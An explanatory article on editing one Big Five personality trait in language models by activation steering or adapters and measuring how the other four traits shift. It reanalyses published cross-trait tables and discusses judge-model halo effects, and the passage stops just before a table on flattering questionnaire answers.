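# How the other Big Five traits move when one is edited in a language model

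## The Big Five, and what it means to edit one trait

The Big Five is a psychological model that describes human personality along five continuous dimensions: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Many papers call it OCEAN, after the initials. Psychologists derived the five dimensions from analyses of the ordinary words people use to describe themselves and each other, rather than from a theory of the mind (John et al., 2008).

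Researchers now apply the same five dimensions to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They score a model on each trait, and they can raise or lower one trait by changing the model's internals. The trait they mean to change is the target trait, and the other four are off-target traits. The off-target traits usually move too, which is called co-movement. For example, making an assistant more conscientious may also make it warmer, calmer or duller.

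The table below defines the traits. The definitions of the high ends follow Cho and Cheong (2025), in *Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts*, and those of the low ends follow *Estimating the Personality of White-Box Language Models* (2022). The last column is based on a user's message to a chatbot: "My sister wants help moving house on Saturday, but I have an exam on Monday."

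| Trait | High end | Low end | How the high end might show in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | imaginative, curious | dogmatic, cautious | It proposes something unusual, such as having the sister quiz the user while they pack. |
| Conscientiousness | organised, self-disciplined, reliable | sloppy, careless | It sets out an hour-by-hour timetable for the weekend. |
| Extraversion | outgoing, energetic, assertive | reserved, solitary | It suggests ringing round all their friends and making a party of the move. |
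| Agreeableness | compassionate, cooperative, trusting | unreliable, boastful | It considers what the sister needs and offers a kind way to say "only until noon". |
| Neuroticism | prone to anxiety, anger or low mood | secure, confident | It dwells on failing the exam and on the sister's resentment. |

Neuroticism is the only Big Five trait for which a high score is undesirable. Some papers reverse the scale and report "emotional stability" instead, so it helps to check the sign before interpreting any result.

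A language model's "personality" is a measured regularity in what the model writes or selects. Psychologists disagree about whether a human trait is an inner cause of behaviour or only a summary of it, but for models the summary meaning is enough. A model that scores 4.5 out of 5 on neuroticism produces anxious-sounding text across many test questions, but the score doesn't show whether the model feels anything. The score describes the model under particular instructions and settings, since changing either can change the text.

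### Two ways to edit a trait

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a long list of numbers, its activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). Activation steering adds a fixed vector to those numbers while the model writes:

h ← h + αv

Here h is the activation at one layer, v is a direction that represents the trait, and α sets the strength of the edit. The model's learned weights don't change, so setting α to zero restores the original model.

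The vector v comes from a subtraction. Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, collected 1,000 short first-person statements for each trait, half expressing the trait and half its opposite. "I like to see the best in others" is one of the agreeable ones. They fed each statement to the model as if it were the model's own reply to "Tell me about yourself", recorded the activations and averaged them within each half. Their most effective vector was

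v = (mean activation on high-trait text − mean activation on low-trait text) / 2

Dividing the difference between the two averages by two means that an α of 1 moves the activations by the distance from the midpoint between the averages to the high-trait average. In Gemma 3 12B, a mid-sized Google model, openness rose most at an α of 8, so a strong edit probably takes the activations well beyond where ordinary high-openness text would put them.

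Other researchers build the same kind of vector from different material. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses trait vectors to measure personality rather than to change it. It prompts the model into a high-trait and then a low-trait persona, subtracts the averages and rescales the result to length one. An α of 8 on that scale would be a push of a different size, so readers need to know the unit to compare strengths across papers.

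The subtraction keeps every average difference between the two sets of text, including differences in off-target traits. If the agreeable statements sound calmer than the disagreeable ones, v contains some calmness, and steering with it will probably lower neuroticism as well.

A weight edit changes the parameters themselves. In fine-tuning, the developer continues the model's training on chosen examples, say several thousand answers in a very outgoing voice, until text of that kind becomes more likely. An adapter is a cheaper version. The usual kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), freezes each original weight matrix W and trains a small correction ΔW, stored as the product of two thin matrices. A square matrix with 4,096 rows holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-8 correction to it needs only 65,536. The edited matrix is

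W′ = W + sΔW

where s scales the correction. At s = 0 the model is unedited, at s = 1 the adapter has its trained strength, and at s = 0.5 the correction is half as large. A negative s reverses the correction, though nothing guarantees that an extraversion adapter run backwards yields a convincing introvert. That is one reason to train two adapters for a trait, an amplifier to raise it and a suppressor to lower it.

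This simple kind of steering adds the same v for every input. A weight edit instead adds sΔWx to the edited matrix's output, where x is the matrix's input, so it can act strongly on one kind of question and barely at all on another. It can also pick up whatever the training examples have in common besides the target trait, such as length, tone or politeness.

Researchers usually compare both methods with prompting, where the user describes the desired personality in words. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) reports that explicit personality cues in a prompt consistently overrode steering vectors. A fair test of an edit therefore uses the same prompt before and after.

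### How a trait gets its score

The oldest instrument is the self-report questionnaire. The Big Five Inventory has 44 short statements, which a person rates from 1 ("disagree strongly") to 5 ("agree strongly"). The score for each trait is the average of its ratings. The IPIP-NEO-120, a public-domain questionnaire, has 120 items covering thirty narrower facets of the five traits. The MPI-120 (Machine Personality Inventory) adapts it for language models by rewording the items in the second person and having the model pick a lettered option. Blas and colleagues allowed the model exactly one token for each reply. That makes the test quick and means it takes little compute, but it records only the model's choice of letter, not the kind of longer text that chatbot users read.

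Situational questions come closer to real use. The tester describes a scene and asks what the model would do. Blas and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 write such questions from the MPI-120 items, with each scene relevant to one trait. In one example, the reader is walking home past children who are throwing rocks at a tied-up dog. The steered model completed an answer beginning "I would", up to 64 tokens long.

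With thousands of written answers to score, researchers usually use a judge model, a second language model that rates each answer for a trait, typically from 1 to 5. Blas and colleagues used GPT-5.1 for their final comparison of methods. To search for the best steering strength, they used a cheaper classifier trained on the same statements used to produce the steering vectors. They call the classifier biased for this reason. It gives higher scores to text that resembles the statements, whether or not the answer shows the trait in the situation it responds to.

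The measured effect of an edit depends on the instrument. Blas and colleagues compared six ways of building the vector across 14 models. The vector described above had the strongest effect, or tied for it, in 89.5% of comparisons on the situational questions but only 47.3% on the MPI-120. A claim that an edit "raised agreeableness" is therefore incomplete unless it names the instrument used.

### Why the five traits are not independent

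In people, the Big Five traits correlate, so when an edit to one trait moves the others, the edit is not necessarily at fault. *Experiences Build Characters* (2026), a paper on personality in language models, nevertheless calls the traits "empirically orthogonal constructs", meaning that they do not correlate.

The middle column below gives correlations from *The General Factor of Personality* (van der Linden, te Nijenhuis and Bakker, 2010), which pooled 212 sets of correlations covering 144,117 people. According to *The General Factor of Personality as Ego-Resiliency* (Dunkel, van der Linden and colleagues, 2021), the pool included every peer-reviewed article from 2000 to 2008 that reported correlations among the five traits, and the analysis corrected for unreliable questionnaires and for samples with an unusually narrow spread of scores. *The shared variance amongst the measures of individual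 differences and trait EI* (Zadorozhny, Petrides and colleagues, 2026) reuses these figures. The right-hand column gives uncorrected correlations from *Regional Personality Differences in Great Britain* (Rentfrow, Jokela and Lamb, 2015), based on Big Five Inventory responses from about 386,000 British residents.

| Pair of traits | Meta-analysis (corrected) | British survey (raw) |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness and agreeableness | .43 | .25 |
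| Conscientiousness and neuroticism | −.43 | −.22 |
| Agreeableness and neuroticism | −.36 | −.30 |
| Openness and extraversion | .43 | .21 |
| Extraversion and neuroticism | −.36 | −.34 |
| Conscientiousness and extraversion | .29 | .12 |
| Extraversion and agreeableness | .26 | .13 |
| Openness and agreeableness | .21 | .05 |
| Openness and conscientiousness | .20 | −.02 |
| Openness and neuroticism | −.17 | −.08 |

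A correlation of .43 is moderate. It means that the two traits share about 18% of their variance (.43 squared), so a person can easily be conscientious without being especially kind. The raw correlations are smaller, and correcting for the scales' unreliability explains only part of the gap. Dividing the British correlation of .25 between conscientiousness and agreeableness by the square root of the product of the two scales' reliabilities (.83 and .77) raises it to about .31, still short of .43. The signs of the correlations are more consistent than their sizes. Nine of the ten pairs agree in sign, and the exception is close to zero in the British data.

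The size of the correlations between traits also depends on the length of the questionnaire, so there is no single human value to compare a language model with. In *Psychometric Evaluation of Chinese-Language 44-Item and 10-Item Big Five Personality Inventories*, the average correlation between traits, ignoring sign, was .33 with all 44 items and .18 with ten items taken from the same 44.

The larger correlations tend to fall within two groups of traits. *The Overall Strength of the GFP* (2017), a book chapter on personality structure, traces the discovery of this pattern to Digman, who in 1997 extracted two broader factors from the Big Five and labelled them alpha and beta. DeYoung, Peterson and Higgins later renamed them stability, which covers agreeableness, conscientiousness and low neuroticism, and plasticity, which covers extraversion and openness. In the meta-analytic column, the correlations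 have an average size of .41 for the four pairs within a group and .25 for the six pairs across groups. The grouping is loose, since extraversion and neuroticism are in different groups but correlate as strongly as agreeableness and neuroticism, which share one.

The two broader factors also correlate with each other. *The Overall Strength of the GFP* compares several models on 21 sets of human data. In the set with 51,410 respondents, a model fits much better when the two factors can correlate (0.93 on an index where 1 is a perfect fit) than when they can't (0.37). Some psychologists infer a single general factor above these two, because people with one socially desirable trait tend to have the others.

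Others doubt that the general factor corresponds to anything in the person. Van der Linden, Dunkel and Wu (2021), in *Is there a meaningful general factor of personality?*, defend it but describe the opposing view, which they attribute to Ashton and colleagues, that the correlations between traits mostly reflect how psychologists measure personality. The same question arises for language models, because a judge model's overall assessment of an answer can shift all five trait scores (a halo effect).

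If edits followed the human pattern, raising conscientiousness would raise agreeableness and lower neuroticism, and raising extraversion would raise openness. This prediction is only rough, because the human correlations describe differences between people at one moment, whereas an edit changes a single model. Patterns at one level need not hold at another. In the British survey, for example, openness had almost no correlation with conscientiousness (−.02) or agreeableness (.05) among individuals. When Rentfrow and colleagues averaged the same answers within 380 local districts, the correlations between districts were −.39 and −.38. We therefore can't judge whether a model is broken or has been edited cleanly just by whether it follows the human pattern.

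A reader needs to know which traits an edit moved, in which direction, and how far compared with the target. A cross-trait table can show all of this, with the edited traits as rows and the measured traits as columns. Suppose an edit raises agreeableness by 1.2 points on a five-point scale and neuroticism falls by 0.6. The fall is in the direction that human data would suggest, but it is half the size of the intended change, which is a lot if the aim was to change agreeableness alone.

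## Measuring what else moved

An edit can succeed on its target trait and still change much else about an answer. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2025) steered Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, away from conscientiousness, then asked how it would approach an essay that all its classmates had already finished. The steered model proposed to wing it and play video games, which fits low conscientiousness. It also wrote, "Everyone fails at these things! I can't even think straight! My brain hurts!" A judge model that scores only conscientiousness rates this answer low, but doesn't show the experimenter that the answer has also become anxious.

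Many studies check only the target trait in this way. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026), for example, tunes one trait at a time and leaves a benchmark of all five traits to future work. Without such a benchmark, nobody can tell a precise edit from one that changes the model's overall behavior.

### Filling in the cross-trait table

The procedure is simple, though it takes eleven rounds of testing:

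1. Score the unedited model on all five traits, with neutral prompts that don't mention personality.
2. Raise one trait and score all five again.
3. Lower the same trait at the same strength, with the same prompts and generation settings, and score all five again.
4. For each of the five traits, subtract the score under the lowering edit from the score under the raising edit. The five differences form the target trait's row in the table.
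5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the other four traits.

In activation steering, "the same strength" means adding +αv in one direction and −αv in the other. Equal strength is harder to guarantee for weight edits, because an amplifier and a suppressor trained separately may differ in strength even when both run at full scale.

Each cell of the table is a high-minus-low contrast. For an edit that targets trait A, the contrast in trait B is

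Δ(A→B) = score of B with A raised − score of B with A lowered

The subtraction removes any effect the two edits share. For instance, if any strong push makes the model's writing sloppier, both edits lower its conscientiousness score and the contrast doesn't show the drop. The contrast therefore measures the effect of the edit's direction well, but is a poor measure of general damage.

The contrast also doesn't show how much of the change comes from each direction, which is why the first step matters. A developer who only wants a kinder assistant would learn little from the contrast alone. In the 2025 paper, Llama-3-8B scored 4.2 out of 5 for agreeableness when unedited, 4.5 when steered up and 1.3 when steered down. The contrast is 3.2, but only 0.3 of it comes from raising the trait. In Qwen-14B, a model from Alibaba, the scores were 3.9, 3.7 and 1.8, so the contrast was 1.9 even though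 the edit meant to raise agreeableness slightly lowered it.

Three summaries make the table easier to read. The simplest is the largest off-target change, which is the largest contrast in the row, ignoring sign and excluding the target trait. It identifies the worst side effect, but it tends to be somewhat too high because it is the largest of four noisy numbers.

The leakage ratio uses the whole row:

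leakage ratio of A = (average of |Δ(A→B)| over the four off-target traits) / |Δ(A→A)|

A ratio of 0 means that only the target moved, and a ratio of 1 means that the other traits moved, on average, as much as the target. The numerator and denominator both ignore sign, so the ratio doesn't show whether the target moved in the intended direction. Blas and colleagues instead measure leakage by the correlations that steering introduces between traits.

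The last summary is asymmetry, the difference between Δ(A→B) and Δ(B→A). A human correlation has one value for each pair of traits, but a cross-trait table has two. Raising openness may make a model much calmer even if making the model calmer barely changes its openness. The row for one trait therefore can't be used to predict the side effects of editing the other.

### The table for Llama

Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, applied this procedure to activation steering in two small models, Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B. They reused the steering method from the 2025 paper. It computes a difference-of-averages vector for each trait at every layer, then combines the layers' vectors into one weighted average. During generation, it adds that vector at two layers, one fixed in advance for each trait and one that depends on the prompt.

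To score the models, Bhandari and colleagues turned the Big Five Inventory into an interview. The models answered in free text, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rated the answers from 1 to 5, so no contrast between scores can exceed 4. In the 2025 paper, GPT-4o-mini's instructions list signs of the trait being rated, such as empathy, trust and altruism for agreeableness, and require a brief explanation before the rating.

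The study's main purpose was to find out whether the co-movement came from overlap between the vectors. The usual measure of overlap is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. In the 2025 paper, the openness and extraversion vectors had a cosine of 0.68, and those for agreeableness and neuroticism had one of −0.55. Bhandari and colleagues therefore compared six treatments of the vectors:

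- C0 leaves the vectors unmodified.
- C1, soft symmetric whitening, adjusts all five together in a way meant to shrink the overlaps without removing them.
- C2, greedy orthogonalisation, takes the vectors in order and subtracts from each whatever it shares with those before it.
- C3, selective orthogonalisation, makes that subtraction only for pairs whose cosine exceeds 0.5 in size.
- C4, soft projection, subtracts only half of the overlap for such pairs.
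- C5, hard orthonormalisation, adjusts all five together until every pair is exactly perpendicular and every vector has length one.

Two vectors with a cosine of 0.68 are 47 degrees apart. C5 turns each of them outwards by about 21 degrees, so both still point mostly in their original directions. C2 leaves the first unchanged and turns the second by 43 degrees, so the result depends on which trait comes first.

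The next table gives the contrasts for Llama under C5, where the vectors no longer overlap. The leakage ratios in the last column are calculated from the published contrasts.

| Edited trait | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism | Leakage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | **2.90** | 1.90 | 3.00 | 2.70 | −3.00 | 0.91 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.44 | **2.89** | −1.11 | 2.56 | −2.00 | 0.62 |
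| Extraversion | 1.88 | −0.38 | **3.00** | 1.25 | −2.50 | 0.50 |
| Agreeableness | 2.89 | 2.78 | 2.44 | **3.67** | −3.11 | 0.76 |
| Neuroticism | −1.38 | −2.50 | −1.63 | −3.13 | **3.25** | 0.66 |

For openness, the four off-target changes average (1.90 + 3.00 + 2.70 + 3.00) / 4 = 2.65, and dividing by the target change of 2.90 gives 0.91. Extraversion and neuroticism each moved slightly more than openness, so a reader would struggle to tell from this row alone which trait Bhandari and colleagues had meant to edit. The extraversion edit was the most selective of the five. It barely changed conscientiousness, but it still changed neuroticism by 2.50 points.

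Each cell probably averages only eight to ten answers, one for each Big Five Inventory item on the target trait. Every value is a multiple of one tenth in the openness row, one eighth in the extraversion and neuroticism rows, and one ninth in the other two, which matches the number of items the inventory has for each trait. If the judge changes its rating of a single answer by one point, the cell moves by 0.10 to 0.13. Answers to questions about one trait may also be weak evidence about the other four.

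The published tables have no error bars, but they contain an accidental repeat of the experiment. C1 was meant to be a gentler version of C5. Its formula is identical to C5's when its one adjustable setting is zero, and the study's diagnostics for Llama show the same result for both, with no cosine above 0.00000001. The two treatments must have produced practically the same vectors, but their tables differ by about 0.1 per cell on average and by up to 0.25. The leakage ratio for extraversion is 0.60 in one and 0.50 in the other.

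Differences of that size are probably noise, so the table is not good evidence that the extraversion edit is cleaner than the conscientiousness edit. The gap between extraversion and openness is much larger and appears under both treatments.

Several of the asymmetries are also too large to be noise. Editing openness moved neuroticism by −3.00, while editing neuroticism moved openness by only −1.38. Editing agreeableness moved extraversion by 2.44, while editing extraversion moved agreeableness by about half as much. But agreeableness and neuroticism moved each other by almost the same amount (−3.11 and −3.13). These comparisons are less certain than they look, because the two cells for each pair come from different rows and apparently from answers to different questions.

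All these ratios describe strong edits. A target contrast of 3 is three-quarters of the maximum the scale allows, and a trait near the end of the scale can't move much further. If the edit is made stronger still, the other traits can keep changing while the target doesn't, which raises the ratio. A milder edit may change the other traits less in proportion to the target. To compare two methods fairly, a tester would adjust both to produce the same target change, then compare the other traits.

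### Ministral and the failed edit

The same treatment gives these results for Ministral:

| Edited trait | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism | Leakage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | **3.10** | 2.30 | 2.70 | 2.80 | −2.50 | 0.83 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.11 | **2.44** | 0.67 | 2.00 | −1.56 | 0.55 |
| Extraversion | 2.38 | 2.13 | **3.25** | 3.00 | −1.63 | 0.70 |
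| Agreeableness | 2.00 | 0.56 | 2.22 | 2.78 | −2.33 | 0.64 |
| Neuroticism | −0.50 | −0.88 | −1.13 | −0.50 | **−0.13** | not meaningful |

The neuroticism edit failed. The target moved by 0.13 points in the wrong direction, about as much as if one judge had scored one answer a point differently. The leakage ratio is 5.8, but it is that high only because the formula divides by a number close to zero. Under C4 the target change was exactly 0.00, so the ratio is undefined. A tester can avoid this problem by choosing a minimum target change in advance and calculating the ratio only for edits that reach it.

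In the failed row, extraversion still fell by 1.13 and conscientiousness by 0.88, so the vector did change what the model wrote, though not on the trait it is named after. Bhandari and colleagues attribute the failure to the model's own training rather than to overlap between the vectors, since it persisted under every treatment. The 2025 paper offers some support for this. In that paper, unedited Ministral scored 1.0 on neuroticism, the lowest possible score, and upward steering raised the score only to 2.0.

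The other four ratios are between 0.55 and 0.83, much like Llama's, and openness again has the highest. Individual cells don't carry over as well. Editing agreeableness raised conscientiousness by 2.78 on Llama but by only 0.56 on Ministral. Editing conscientiousness on Ministral raised agreeableness by 2.00, a strong asymmetry, while on Llama the two effects were nearly the same size. A developer who has the table for one model thus has a fair idea of how much an edit to another will move the other traits, but not of which traits will move.

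### Why perpendicular vectors don't isolate a trait

Perpendicular vectors are appealing because they seem to guarantee that editing one trait won't change another. Suppose a model's later layers detect trait B from how far the activations extend along B's vector. Adding αv, where v is the vector for trait A, changes that distance by α times the overlap between the two vectors. If they are perpendicular, the overlap is zero and trait B shouldn't change.

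Some steering methods build on this idea. *PERSONA* (2026) combines orthogonal (perpendicular) personality vectors from a set to build more complex characters. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) trains its vectors one after another so that each accounts for the earlier ones. It presents the resulting drop in cosines between vectors as enabling independent control of several traits.

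The interference study suggests that low cosines between trait vectors aren't enough to prevent side effects. Across nine edits on two models, excluding the failed neuroticism edit on Ministral, unmodified vectors moved the target trait by an average of 2.97 points, and the largest off-target change averaged 3.03. With fully perpendicular vectors, the figures were 3.03 and 2.71. The largest side effect was therefore about as large as the intended effect with unmodified vectors, and about nine-tenths as large with perpendicular ones.

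Bhandari and colleagues correctly conclude that orthonormalisation doesn't consistently reduce the largest off-target change, although it did help somewhat. The largest off-target change shrank in six of the nine edits, stayed the same in two and grew in one, the agreeableness edit on Llama. Some of these changes are within the noise. The biggest improvement was for agreeableness on Ministral, where the largest off-target change fell from 3.3 to 2.3.

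The change in the leakage ratio can't be calculated, because the ratio requires all four off-target values. The January 2026 preprint has full tables for C1 to C5, but for the unmodified vectors it gives only the target change and the largest off-target change. It also omits the sign of the target change, so the 0.7 for neuroticism on unmodified Ministral could be a rise or a fall. The missing values may be in the version that Bhandari and colleagues published in *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in July 2026.

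The treatments that left some overlap are the nearest substitute. The table below gives the leakage ratios for Llama under all five modifications, again calculated from the published contrasts.

| Treatment | Largest cosine left | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1, soft whitening | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
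| C2, greedy | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.23 (reversed) | 0.51 (reversed) | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| C3, selective | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| C4, soft projection | 0.53 | 1.02 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| C5, hard | 0.00 | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.66 |

The five ratios average 0.76 under C4, which left the most overlap, and 0.69 under C5, which left none. Removing the remaining overlap therefore made little difference, at least between these two treatments.

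There are several possible reasons. A model may not detect a trait along the same direction that a researcher finds by subtracting averages. Its later layers also transform the activations in ways that simple geometry doesn't capture. And because the model reads its own output, an answer that opens warmly is likely to stay calm and cooperative regardless of the vectors' geometry. Bhandari and colleagues point to the training data, in which the traits occur together.

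The study didn't test orthonormalising the vectors separately at each layer, which might work better. The treatments made the layer-averaged vectors perpendicular, but the method adds them at particular layers, where the direction for each trait may differ from the average.

Yap (2026) found similar evidence for different traits in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*. Yap steered a larger model, Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, on five traits of AI agents, such as autonomy and persistence. The vectors for risk calibration and eagerness to use tools were almost perpendicular (cosine −0.017), yet both made the model ask the user for help less often, by similar amounts (0.51 and 0.60 standard deviations). Yap counted the model's actions rather than asking a judge, so a judge's general impression can't explain the result. However, the tool-use vector led the model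 to do more on its own, whereas the risk vector mostly stopped it from acting.

### What happened to fluency

Bhandari and colleagues also report that the modified vectors made Llama's answers less fluent than in the 2025 paper, with fluency again scored from 1 to 5. With openness raised and lowered, the scores fell from 5.0 and 3.8 respectively to about 4.4 and 2.8 under C3, C4 and C5. For conscientiousness, they fell from 4.8 and 3.5 to 4.3 and 3.1 under C1. The largest fall was for extraversion, from 4.9 and 4.3 to 3.8 and 3.6. Bhandari and colleagues infer that orthonormalisation removes something the traits share that the model needs to write well.

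The evidence that losing shared components damages fluency is weaker than it first appears. In the 2025 paper, the openness edit on Llama had a contrast of only 1.2, while the unmodified vectors in the 2026 study gave 3.1. The newer openness edit was evidently much stronger, and stronger steering tends to damage fluency by itself. Openness fluency was also about the same under C3 and C5, although C3 leaves considerable overlap and C5 leaves none. If the loss of shared components were the cause, C5 should have done more damage.

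The comparison for extraversion is fairer because the contrast was 3.0 in both papers, and some of the fall for extraversion may well be due to the treatment. But openness fluency was 4.1 and 3.2 under C1 and 4.4 and 2.8 under C5, even though the vectors are practically the same. Differences of 0.3 or 0.4 can therefore arise by chance, which makes the fall for conscientiousness hard to interpret.

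It is also unclear what the judge was rating when it scored fluency, because the wording of the prompt it received is unknown. Under the prompt printed as the fluency template in the 2025 paper, the judge rates how strongly the answer reflects the personality trait, with no mention of fluency. This is probably a copying error in the appendix, since the trait and fluency scores sometimes differ widely. For example, Llama steered away from neuroticism scored 1.0 for the trait and 5.0 for fluency.

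### How a reversed edit can look clean

Judged by the leakage ratio alone, greedy orthogonalisation (C2) is the best treatment for Llama. Its ratios average 0.54, well below those of any other treatment, and its ratio of 0.23 for conscientiousness is the lowest in the study. The individual contrasts show what went wrong. In this table each edit has a column, and the rows are the measured traits:

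| Measured trait (Llama, C2) | Conscientiousness edit | Extraversion edit |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.11 | −2.00 |
| Conscientiousness | **−3.00** | 0.63 |
| Extraversion | 2.33 | **−3.13** |
| Agreeableness | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| Neuroticism | −0.11 | 2.88 |

Both edits moved their target trait the wrong way. A developer who used the first vector to make an assistant more organised would have made it careless and rather outgoing. Neither the leakage ratio nor the cosines can show this, because the ratio ignores the sign of the target change and a reversed vector is still perpendicular to all the others.

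Bhandari and colleagues recorded a warning sign when they measured how much of each original vector every treatment retained, on a scale where 1 apparently means the same direction and −1 the opposite one. The values ranged from 0.83 to 0.94 for C5 and from −1.00 to 0.63 for C2. The greedy method should leave the first vector unchanged, so a value of −1.00 means that something reversed a vector. The likely cause is the software, because standard routines for this calculation can flip the sign of any vector.

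If so, swapping the labels "high" and "low" would correct the mistake, since it reverses the sign of every contrast for that edit and changes nothing else. The conscientiousness edit would then raise its target by 3.00 points, lower extraversion by 2.33 and leave the other three traits almost unchanged. That would be the most selective conscientiousness edit any treatment produced on Llama. C2 had no such advantage on Ministral, where it reversed neither edit and its leakage ratio for conscientiousness was 0.55, the same as C5's.

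## Telling a change in the model from an artefact of scoring

A cross-trait table can show two traits moving together because of the questions, the model's writing or the judge, even when the edit didn't link them. Most of these artefacts leave signs in the published numbers, and most are easy to test for.

### One impression, five scores

A judge that favours an answer may score it higher on everything. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) had GPT-4 rate summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance in a single reply. When the researchers moved coherence to other places in the list, the ratings before it influenced its score. A judge that writes five trait scores in one reply could have the same problem.

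Separate calls reduce the halo effect but don't remove it. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had language models grade Brazilian school essays on five competencies. He removed the part of each score predicted by the essay's overall quality and the judge's severity, then measured how strongly the remainders correlated across competencies. When the judge graded each competency in a separate call, the median correlation fell from .31 to .16, with declines for five of the six judges. On two sets of English essays, he found no good evidence that language models show more halo than trained human graders. The study is an unreviewed preprint, and the figures for personality may differ from those for essays. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also has its judges score one criterion at a time to limit the halo effect.

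The judge template that Bhandari and colleagues published in 2025 has the judge score one trait per call. If they kept it for the later interference study, one trait's score couldn't influence another's, but each score could still reflect the judge's general impression of the answer.

If a halo effect alone drove the scores, the four desirable traits would rise together while neuroticism fell. In Bhandari and colleagues' Llama table for perpendicular vectors, 18 of the 20 off-target contrasts have the signs a halo effect would produce. On Ministral, all 16 do, leaving out the failed neuroticism edit. But the correlations between these traits in people predict the same signs, so the pattern is only a reason to suspect a halo effect.

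The two exceptions are more informative. Raising conscientiousness on Llama lowered extraversion by 1.11 points, and raising extraversion lowered conscientiousness by 0.38. Both effects stay negative under all five treatments of the vectors, after accounting for the direction of the reversed edits. Scores that reflected only a general preference for or against the answers wouldn't show this pattern, so a halo effect can't explain the whole table.

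The judge's instructions can also link traits. In the 2025 template from Bhandari and colleagues, the signs of extraversion include enthusiasm and positive affect (good mood), and the signs of neuroticism include negative affect. A cheerful answer will therefore tend to score higher on extraversion and lower on neuroticism, even if the judge follows its instructions perfectly.

A tester can check a judge for halo by changing one trait in a text by hand and holding another constant. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) uses a similar test, in which a model rates one attribute of something with and without a flattering or unflattering description of an unrelated attribute. To adapt this to personality, a tester could add either a warm sentence or a rude one to a revision timetable. The timetable is equally organised in both versions, so a difference in the conscientiousness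 score is probably halo.

The judge's ratings should also agree with people's ratings. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026), 151 people and a panel of three judge models rated chatbot answers on five traits designed for chatbots, such as guardedness and verbosity. The two sets of ratings correlated at .51 on average, ranging from .25 for deference to .63 for guardedness. This level of agreement is useful but still allows large errors on a single trait.

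Much of the evidence on scoring the Big Five comes from studies of people rather than edited models, and it is mixed. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023), GPT-4's estimates of users' traits correlated on average at .276 with ratings by their Facebook friends and at .304 with their self-ratings. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025) describes another study in which human raters consistently did better than GPT-4.

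Rerunning the judge isn't enough to tell whether the model changed, because a judge can make the same mistake each time. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) reports agreement above .85 between repeated runs on all five traits, but also a persistent gap in validity. Having people rate a sample of the edited model's answers is the better check, which Bhandari and colleagues leave to future work.

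### Questions about the wrong trait

The contrasts that Bhandari and colleagues published are multiples of one tenth, one ninth or one eighth, depending on how many inventory items the edited trait has. An average of ten whole-number ratings is always a multiple of one tenth, and so is the difference between two such averages. The fraction therefore shows how many answers were averaged in each cell.

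If each trait had its own questions, the step would depend on the measured trait instead. These examples come from the Llama table for perpendicular vectors:

| Edited trait (items) | Measured trait (items) | Published contrast | As a fraction with the edited trait's items | Nearest value with the measured trait's items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness (10) | Conscientiousness (9) | 1.90 | 19/10 | 1.89 |
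| Conscientiousness (9) | Openness (10) | 1.44 | 13/9 | 1.40 |
| Extraversion (8) | Openness (10) | 1.88 | 15/8 | 1.90 |
| Agreeableness (9) | Neuroticism (8) | −3.11 | −28/9 | −3.13 |
| Neuroticism (8) | Openness (10) | −1.38 | −11/8 | −1.40 |

In 16 of that table's off-target cells, the edited trait and the measured trait have different numbers of items. All 16 values are consistent with the edited trait's number of items. Only three are also consistent with the measured trait's number, and those three are whole numbers, which are consistent with any number of items.

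Across the paper's ten tables, 247 of the 250 values fit the edited trait's count. A random number with two decimal places would fit about one time in ten. The three exceptions are in Llama's conscientiousness rows and are eighths instead of ninths, perhaps because one rating was missing.

The likely explanation is that the model answered only the edited trait's questions, and the judge then rated those answers for all five traits. This is an inference, because neither paper specifies which questions it used to score the off-target traits or links to code that would settle it. The printed judge template fits this explanation because it accepts any trait name with any question and answer.

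One openness question in the 2025 paper by Bhandari and colleagues asks whether a keen painter experiments with new styles. When steered towards openness, Llama began its answer, "Oh, I love experimenting with different painting styles and mediums!" When steered away from openness, it wrote, "I'm not very good at trying new things." Neither answer describes social behaviour, so a judge rating extraversion can use only how enthusiastic they sound. For neuroticism, the judge has little more than one self-doubting sentence.

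Those ratings may still be right, because a model that sounds enthusiastic about painting may also sound enthusiastic at a party. The tester can check by asking the edited model about parties. If the openness edit also raises extraversion scores on questions meant to measure extraversion, the change extends to social behaviour. If those scores rise only for answers about painting, the judge is probably responding to tone.

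### Flattering answers to questionnaires

Language models tend to answer personality questionnaires in a flattering way. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches of different sizes, starting a new conversation for each batch. The table shows GPT-4's average scores on a five-point scale. The last column gives each change divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread) of scores among people.

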